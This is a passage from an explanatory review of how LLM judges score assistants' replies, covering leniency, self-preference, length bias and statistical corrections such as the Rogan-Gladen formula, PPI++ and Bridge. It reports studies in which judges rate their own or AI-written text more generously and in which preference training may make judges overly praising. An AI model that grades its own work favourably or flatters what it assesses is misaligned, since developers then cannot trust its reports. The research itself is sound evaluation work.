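Rilke and Sliwka didn't test their explanation, which would require changing a model's training data. The three studies also differ in task and in how much information the model had, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of an objective standard. The prompt about the executives contained no performance data, so GPT-5-mini may have had too little information about most of them to rate their work as poor.

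Preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, may also make judges praise too much. If people like encouraging answers, the model may become encouraging when it judges other models too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) asserts that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the raters' biases, but this is a general claim, not a finding. A direct test would compare one model's comments on the same replies before and after preference training, but none seems to have been published, so the idea is still a hypothesis.

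Preference training may not explain leniency in general. The strict judges in the essay and rubric studies were mostly commercial models, which presumably also went through preference training. CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's ratings of critiques, reported many faults, including some that did not exist. Training on human ratings may lead to praise or criticism, depending on what the raters reward.

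### Who wrote the text

A judge may also be lenient toward its own writing and strict toward people's. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) collected feedback on 90 answers in which programming students explained in plain English what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments and OpenAI's o1 wrote 90. Three researchers scored every comment from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written it, and o1 scored them all with the same rubric.

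The researchers gave o1's comments an average score of 8.5 and the teaching assistants' comments 7.9. Compared with the researchers, o1 on average scored its own comments higher and the teaching assistants' comments lower. It overrated how well its own comments recognized correct work, identified mistakes and avoided giving away the answer, and it underrated the teaching assistants' recognition of correct work and their guidance.

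The study shows an association between authorship and score, but o1's comments were also longer, averaging 61 words compared with 35 for the teaching assistants'. With a single judge, it is impossible to tell whether o1 favored its own writing, AI writing in general or longer comments. Having models from other companies score the same 360 comments would help to separate these explanations.

Length seems to matter in its own right. *The Unreliable Judges* compared 71 human experts with six LLMs as raters of free-text answers. The LLMs strongly favored their own answers. They also gave higher scores to answers that were longer or had a more varied vocabulary, while the experts did not. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity during scoring, a technique called steering, and found that wordiness was a major cause of the bias. When they paired answers with the wrong questions,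 long answers kept their high scores but short ones did not.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened in the judging. It also suggests that a judge doesn't have to recognize its own writing to favor it, since neither the experts nor the LLMs could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written an answer.

Familiar wording may also make an LLM judge more lenient. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that LLM judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, and often for similar models too. A preference for such text would fit the German clinical study, where the judges preferred text by models to text by people, but neither result proves that predictable wording caused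 the preference.

Some apparent self-preference may come from judges not knowing the correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written them. But a judge's own wrong responses are all to questions it couldn't answer, and it is poor at judging anyone's responses to those questions. Other models' wrong responses include some to questions the judge could answer, so some of the difference would appear even if the judge had no preference for its own work. Giving the judge a human-written reference reduced the difference, which fits this explanation. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) also argues that confounds distort measurements of self-preference, and estimates that dealing with one central confound could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%.

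Judges don't always favor their own writing. In Overton's test, gpt-oss lowered its own scores the most when the prompt told it to be harsh. Self-preference can't explain all leniency, since the judges in the payment study were also lenient toward texts by other models.

Human raters may favor answers written by people. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of health answers, estimated how the odds of a higher rating changed when the rater and the writer were both human or both from the same model family. The odds ratio was 2.65 for people, 1.66 for Gemini, 1.23 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for MedGemma, which was harder on its own family. Some of the human raters' preference may be deserved, if the human-written answers were better. Otherwise, an LLM judge could look lenient toward AI-written answers partly because the human raters were strict about them.

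### The judge's role

A user who rates a conversation has taken part in it, while an LLM judge usually only reads the transcript. That difference may explain some of GPT-5.1's leniency in the customer-service study, although the evidence is only correlational. It can't explain the leniency in the Indian health study, because the human raters there also only read the replies.

A judge that reads only the reply may also lack the material it needs to find faults. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak give an example in which a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant answers that the passages it retrieved don't contain enough information. A judge that was given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range per square foot. Only the material in the prompt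 changed, so the missing passages clearly caused the leniency here. A more expensive judge didn't make up for missing material. In a larger test of whether judges could tell faulty claims from sound ones, the best of three judges did worse without the source than the worst did with it.

Asking a judge to look for errors can lead it to criticize text that is fine. In one experiment, judges averaged 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer, and 20.9 when they also saw a plausible but irrelevant document. In another, telling the judge what the answer had to do reduced false complaints by 3.6 per answer, more than any other change to the prompt. So written criteria don't necessarily make a judge find more fault. Without them, a judge may apply requirements that nobody set, as judges may have done when the essay rubric didn't state its conventions.

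The way a judge is asked may affect its comments more than its scores, as in the study of graduate writing. An experiment on role would need to ask the same judge about the same conversation twice, once as a user describing how it went and once as an inspector checking a list. Both versions would need the same rating scale, and people would have to do both tasks as well, because a checklist might make them stricter too.

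## How do these differences distort results, and can they be corrected?

A judge that is too lenient or too strict can shift pass rates, reverse rankings or hide real gaps between assistants. Statistical methods can correct part of this error if people label a sample of the replies. These methods work on scores and accept-or-reject verdicts, which are much easier to correct than written comments. Nearly all the evidence for the methods comes from such scores and verdicts or from simulations.

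### What each distortion does

Suppose people score ten replies from an assistant 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and an LLM judge scores each one a point higher where the scale allows. The average rises from 3.6 to 4.4. If a reply needs a 4 to pass, the pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, because the four replies that people scored 3 now pass. If the judge adds the same amount to every assistant's average, the ranking by average score stays the same.

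An offset that differs between assistants can reverse their ranking. Suppose people give assistants A and B average scores of 3.8 and 3.6. If the judge adds 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B, B leads 4.3 to 4.1. This could happen if B came from the same model family as the judge, or if B's mistakes were harder to spot. In the counseling study, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 similarly preferred the version of the counselor that the experts rated lower.

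Score compression can shrink the gaps between assistants while keeping their order. If people give two assistants averages of 2.5 and 3.5, and the judge's scores differ by only a fifth as much, its averages might be 3.9 and 4.1, which many developers would call a tie. If compression doesn't also reduce the judge's random errors, detecting the smaller gap takes about 25 times as many replies, because the number needed grows with the square of the factor by which the gap shrinks.

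Accept-or-reject verdicts suffer from the same compression. How much depends on the judge's true positive rate (TPR) for acceptable replies and its true negative rate (TNR) for faulty ones. Its pass rate combines the acceptable replies it accepts with the faulty ones it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

A judge's errors can shrink the measured gap between assistants. Suppose a judge passes 96% of acceptable replies (a TPR of 0.96) and rejects 25% of unacceptable ones (a TNR of 0.25). *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found rates close to these for LLM judges of comments on students' code. If 70% of an assistant's replies are acceptable, the judge passes 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 89.7% of all the replies. If 50% are acceptable, it passes 85.5%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 4.2. The shrinkage factor is TPR + TNR − 1, known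 as Youden's J, which is 0.21 here. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

As with the solar-cell questions, the same error rates can make a judge look lenient or strict, depending on the assistant's true pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel when the true pass rate is (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), which is about 95% for this judge. The judge's pass rate is too high for any assistant below that level and too low for any assistant above it.

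### Correcting a pass rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

An observed rate of 89.7% gives 0.147 / 0.21 = 70%, and 85.5% gives 50%, so the formula recovers both true rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges.

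Developers don't know the two rates in advance, so they have to estimate them by having people label a sample that the judge has also assessed. Dividing by 0.21 then multiplies any error in the numerator by almost five. With 100 acceptable and 100 faulty replies in the sample, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±18 points around the 70%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. If the developer ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen replies instead, the interval would be about ±6 points, so the correction, though valid, is hardly worth making with a judge this weak.

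Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal TPR and TNR must exceed about 85% on both before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous replies, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, so whether a judge is worth using can depend on the task.

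In their example, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labels. The judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, and accepts 30% of replies. This case is unusually favorable because the formula puts the true rate at zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. For an assistant whose true rate is 50%, an interval that narrow would require about 640 labels with the same judge, split equally between acceptable and faulty replies.

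The correction can also make a ranking of models more or less accurate. Lee and colleagues used six older models whose order in Chatbot Arena votes was clear, from GPT-4 (85% win rate) to LLaMA 13B (21%). They split the votes at random 100 times, each time using one part to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest for testing. The table shows how often ranking the models by the judge's win rates gave the right order for all six.

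| Judge | Votes used as labels | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts were already nearly right, so with few labels the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. The correction helped with more labels, although the smaller test set also made the raw ranking less reliable.

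The formula also works for verdicts about comments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. When similar pairs are rare, a single error on the labeled pairs can change the corrected share a lot. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.2%, but it would be 3.4% if GPT-5.4 had misclassified two of the dissimilar labeled pairs instead of three.

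### Subtracting an offset, and when each correction fails

A simpler method is to measure the judge's average offset on a sample of replies that people have also scored, and subtract it from the judge's overall average. This works on any scale. The number of human labels needed depends on how much the gap between judge and human scores varies from reply to reply. If the gap's standard deviation is one point, 100 labels determine the offset to within about 0.2 points, and 400 to within about 0.1.

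An offset measured on one assistant can be wrong for another. In the example above, the judge's offset was +19.7 points for the assistant with 70% acceptable replies. Subtracting that from the judge's figure of 85.5% for the other assistant gives 65.8%, but the true rate is 50%. The correction formula gives the correct rate because it uses the judge's error rates, which needn't change when the share of acceptable replies does. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the labeled sample and the test set had different shares of acceptable replies.

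But the judge's error rates can also change between assistants. Suppose the second assistant's replies are also 70% acceptable, but its mistakes are a little easier to see, so the judge's TNR for it is 0.35 instead of 0.25. The judge passes 86.7% of its replies. If the developer corrects that figure using the judge's rates for the first assistant, the result is 56%. The correction widens the gap between the two assistants from 3 points to 14, when the true gap is zero.

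*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate on biology. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so its judgments of Gemma's answers were little better than chance. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

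| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts favored the wrong model, and the formula with shared error rates made the mistake much worse. With separate rates, the interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++, a refinement of offset subtraction, is the only method that clearly favored the right model, but it overstated the lead. It calculates

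estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose people accept 62% of a sample of replies, while the judge accepts 88% of the same sample and 90% of all replies. If λ, the weight given to the judge, is 1, the estimate is 64%, the same as subtracting the judge's 26-point offset from 90%. The judge has no influence when λ = 0, so the estimate is 62%. PPI++ sets λ from the data and lowers it when the judge is poor, which limits the harm to the estimate. The drawback is that each assistant needs its own human labels.

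Fiedler recommends checking J for each assistant, and whether it differs between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the formula with shared rates still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

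If J is zero, the judge passes the same share of every assistant's replies, and no formula can recover the difference between the assistants. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires verdicts to be better than random for its correction. Newer work focuses on using human labels efficiently. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach behind PPI++ to rankings in which earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

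### Combining fourteen judges

Another option is to use several judges and hope that their errors cancel. Jain and colleagues tested this on comments about code, not about assistants' replies. Fourteen LLMs commented on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labeled all the comments by six of the models. Labeling five of these sets took about 200 hours, and the sixth set of labels came from an earlier study. The experts considered a comment invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or described code that wasn't in the program. They accepted between 86.5% and 95.4% of each model's comments.

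Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. Its J (the sum of the two rates minus 1) was still 0.37, well above the 0.21 of a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones.

Jain and colleagues say that a general agreeableness bias led the judges to overestimate the share of valid comments. The overestimate should have been small for most of these models, because so few of their comments were invalid. If 93% of comments are valid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones will report that 94.5% are valid. Agreeableness distorts comparisons more. The best and worst sets of comments differed by 8.9 points, which the same judge would shrink to 1.9. The largest error by a single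 judge, however, was an underestimate, 75.2% for Qwen Coder Plus when the experts had accepted 92.8%.

Taking a majority vote didn't solve the problem. A comment needed eight "valid" votes out of 14 to pass, so missing verdicts counted against it. About 9.7% of verdicts were missing, mostly because judges hadn't followed the required output format. Recovering most of them reduced the largest error across the six labeled sets from 14.8 points to 4.8. The majority still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, no better than a typical single judge.

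Voting can't help much when the judges overlook the same faults. If 14 judges each caught a quarter of the invalid comments independently, all 14 would miss the same comment only about 2% of the time. In fact, all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured the same lack of independence in choices between replies.

Jain and colleagues got better results with a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. A missing verdict doesn't count as a veto, so gaps in the data matter less. The rule accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones, and its largest error was 2.8 percentage points. But the threshold of four was chosen using the human labels, and it suits this material. At those rates, wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted comments balance out when about 94% of comments are valid, and the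 share was between 92.8% and 95.4% in five of the six labeled sets. If only 70% of a model's comments were valid, the same rates would produce an estimate of about 88%.

Their most accurate method is a regression that applies the equation for the observed rate to every pairing of a judge with a model that wrote comments. The 14 × 14 pairings give 196 observed acceptance rates, which are used to estimate 42 unknowns: each model's true rate of valid comments and each judge's TPR and TNR. The estimates are the values that best reproduce the observed rates, with a penalty for departing from the rates that the human labels show. The penalty is heaviest for the TNR.

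Without human labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points, because it had no way to separate the judges' shared leniency from good comments. With one labeled set it matched the minority veto, and with five its error on the remaining set averaged 1.2 points. This is a good result, but the test is easier than it sounds, because predicting that each model would match the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average.

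The regression also depends on each judge having the same error rates for every model's comments, and the study's results cast some doubt on that. If the minority veto had its average error rates on GPT-4's comments, its estimate for them would have been about 5 points too high, but no error exceeded 2.8 points. Its error rates on those comments were therefore probably different. GPT-4 had by far the most comments about code that didn't exist, and such comments may be easier to catch.

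### Choosing a judge from a leaderboard

The ranking of LLM judges depends heavily on the test, so choosing the one that agrees best with people on a public test may not avoid these problems. *Reliability without Validity* ranked its 21 judges by kappa on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains people's preferences between replies, JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen reply with a rejected one.

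Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. More than half of the judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Going by the published kappas, only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark.

Some of these changes in rank mean little because the judges were so close together on MT-Bench. Their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, with an average gap of less than 0.01 between neighbors, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama's kappa dropped from 0.47 to 0.28 while most of the others rose, so close rankings don't fully explain its fall. A judge that predicts which reply people will like may be poor at telling which one is correct. These are rankings of judges, so they don't show how much a bad choice of judge would change a ranking of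 assistants.

### How Bridge links human and LLM judgments

The methods so far correct an average or a pass rate. Bridge, which Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, introduced, instead predicts how a person would score each individual reply. It works in five steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible score. Some models make these probabilities available. For others, the researchers asked for a judgment 50 times and counted the scores.
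2. Convert the probabilities into one number on the log-odds scale, the judge's underlying score. For an accept-or-reject verdict, a 90% chance of accepting becomes ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2.
3. Assume that this number depends on how good people find the reply, and on features that affect judges and people differently: judge's underlying score = β × people's underlying score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … Each x is a measurable feature, such as length or the amount of bold text.
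4. Use a sample of human labels to estimate β, each γ, and the cutoffs between people's scores, which resemble the thresholds in the Rasch model.
5. Reverse the equation to get people's underlying score for any reply, and convert it into the probability of each human score.

Suppose β is 2, people's cutoff for accepting a reply is 0.5, and there are no features. The judge's 2.2 becomes 1.1 on people's scale, which is 0.6 above the cutoff, so the predicted chance that a person accepts the reply is 65% instead of 90%. The cutoff corrects for general leniency, and β corrects for the judge's overconfidence or underconfidence. Offset subtraction has no equivalent of β and subtracts the same amount from every reply's score.

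Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two sets of human judgments. BigGen Bench supplied about 2,780 replies that people had scored from 1 to 5 with detailed rubrics, and Chatbot Arena supplied 5,000 comparisons. They used between 20 and 320 human labels, and used no features in the main test.

Bridge improved on the judges' raw output on every measure in both sets, averaged over the six judges. Its most likely score matched the human one more often, and its probabilities were closer to how often people gave each score. It did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and clearly better on BigGen Bench. In a smaller test, putting up to 80 labeled examples into GPT-4o mini's prompt helped only slightly.

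When Bridge includes features of the replies, such as length, it also shows where judges and people differ. All six judges scored longer replies lower than people's ratings would predict. For GPT-4.1 on BigGen Bench, the odds of a higher score were about a third lower for a reply one standard deviation longer. On Chatbot Arena, the judges gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging replies, and more for bold text.

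Bridge's result on length and that of *The Unreliable Judges*, where LLMs favored longer answers and human experts didn't, can both be true because Bridge measures the judge's preference relative to people's. A judge may favor long replies, but less than Chatbot Arena's users do. Bridge's estimates are correlations, since nobody altered the replies to see how the scores would change.

Finding such differences takes many more labels than correcting the scores does. With half of the BigGen Bench data, the method detected only 60% of the differences it found with the full dataset. On technical questions from Chatbot Arena, none of the differences was statistically significant, perhaps because fewer cases remained.

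### How many labels, and what they can't restore

The table compares the number of human labels each method needs. The figures are only a rough guide, because the methods estimate different things with different precision.

| Method | What it estimates | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting an offset | One assistant's average score | About 100 for ±0.2 points, if the gap's standard deviation is one point |
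| Correction formula | A pass rate | About 200 in a favorable case, 640 at a true rate of 50% |
| Minority veto | A verdict on each comment | Enough to choose the threshold; the study used six sets, about 6,000 comments |
| Regression across judges | A new model's share of valid comments | One to five sets of roughly 900 to 1,200 comments |
| Bridge without features | A person's likely score for each reply | 20 to 320 in the tests |

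Correcting a scale with several levels can take more labels than correcting a pass rate, because the developer has to estimate how often each human score goes with each judge score. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-level scale for 1,000 papers, of which 250 deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that score to 312 on average, and a correction with 200 labels brought the estimate down to 265. For "weak reject", the correction barely helped, changing the average from 322 to 280 when the true number was 300. A six-level scale has 30 separate error rates, and 200 labels are few for estimating them all.

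None of these methods can find a problem that the judge never noticed. In the example about cooked rice, a correction could lower the judge's score from 4 to 2, but the judge's comment would still not mention that a week is too long. The correction formula estimates how many faulty replies a judge let through but can't identify them. Bridge adjusts individual scores, but without features it keeps replies in the order of the judge's underlying scores. With features, it can move a reply down for being short or full of bold text, but not for an error that no feature measures. Maia Polo and colleagues leave free-text judgments to future work.

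A reference answer or a better prompt can help an LLM judge detect what it would otherwise miss, which adjusting its scores cannot do. If neither helps, a person has to read the replies.

The corrections also treat the human labels as the truth, so they reproduce people's mistakes. A judge corrected to match the crowd workers in the customer-service study would rate failed tasks as generously as they did. A correction can also go out of date when the judge changes. After the update that made Claude Sonnet much stricter on essays, an offset measured on the older version would have left most of the new version's strictness uncorrected.

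### What to report

Anyone who publishes results from an LLM judge should make it possible to see how far the judge could have distorted them. Fiedler proposes a checklist for accept-or-reject verdicts:

- whether the results are raw or corrected, and by which method
- whether they concern one assistant or a comparison
- how many human labels there were, and whether they came from each assistant or only from one
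- confidence intervals, and which sources of error they include
- the judge's TPR, TNR and J
- for comparisons, the difference in J between the assistants
- a weaker conclusion if these figures are poor

*Reliability without Validity* recommends checking the judge itself by reporting kappa alongside exact agreement, testing the judge on at least two benchmarks of different kinds, showing it each pair of replies in both orders, and repeating the test at least three times. Repetition alone is not enough, because a judge can be consistent and still biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts every time but was the judge most influenced by which reply came first.

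Neither checklist covers comments. To assess comments, readers need the judge's precision and recall in flagging problems, and measuring these requires people to look for problems without seeing the judge's list. For scores, the offset is more informative when researchers report it separately for each assistant and for replies that people rated low and high.

Reported alone, the invented judge's pass rate of 89.7% (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25) would make the assistant look excellent. A proper report would also state that the judge rejected only 25% of faulty replies in a sample of 200 labeled by people, and that the corrected pass rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 88%.
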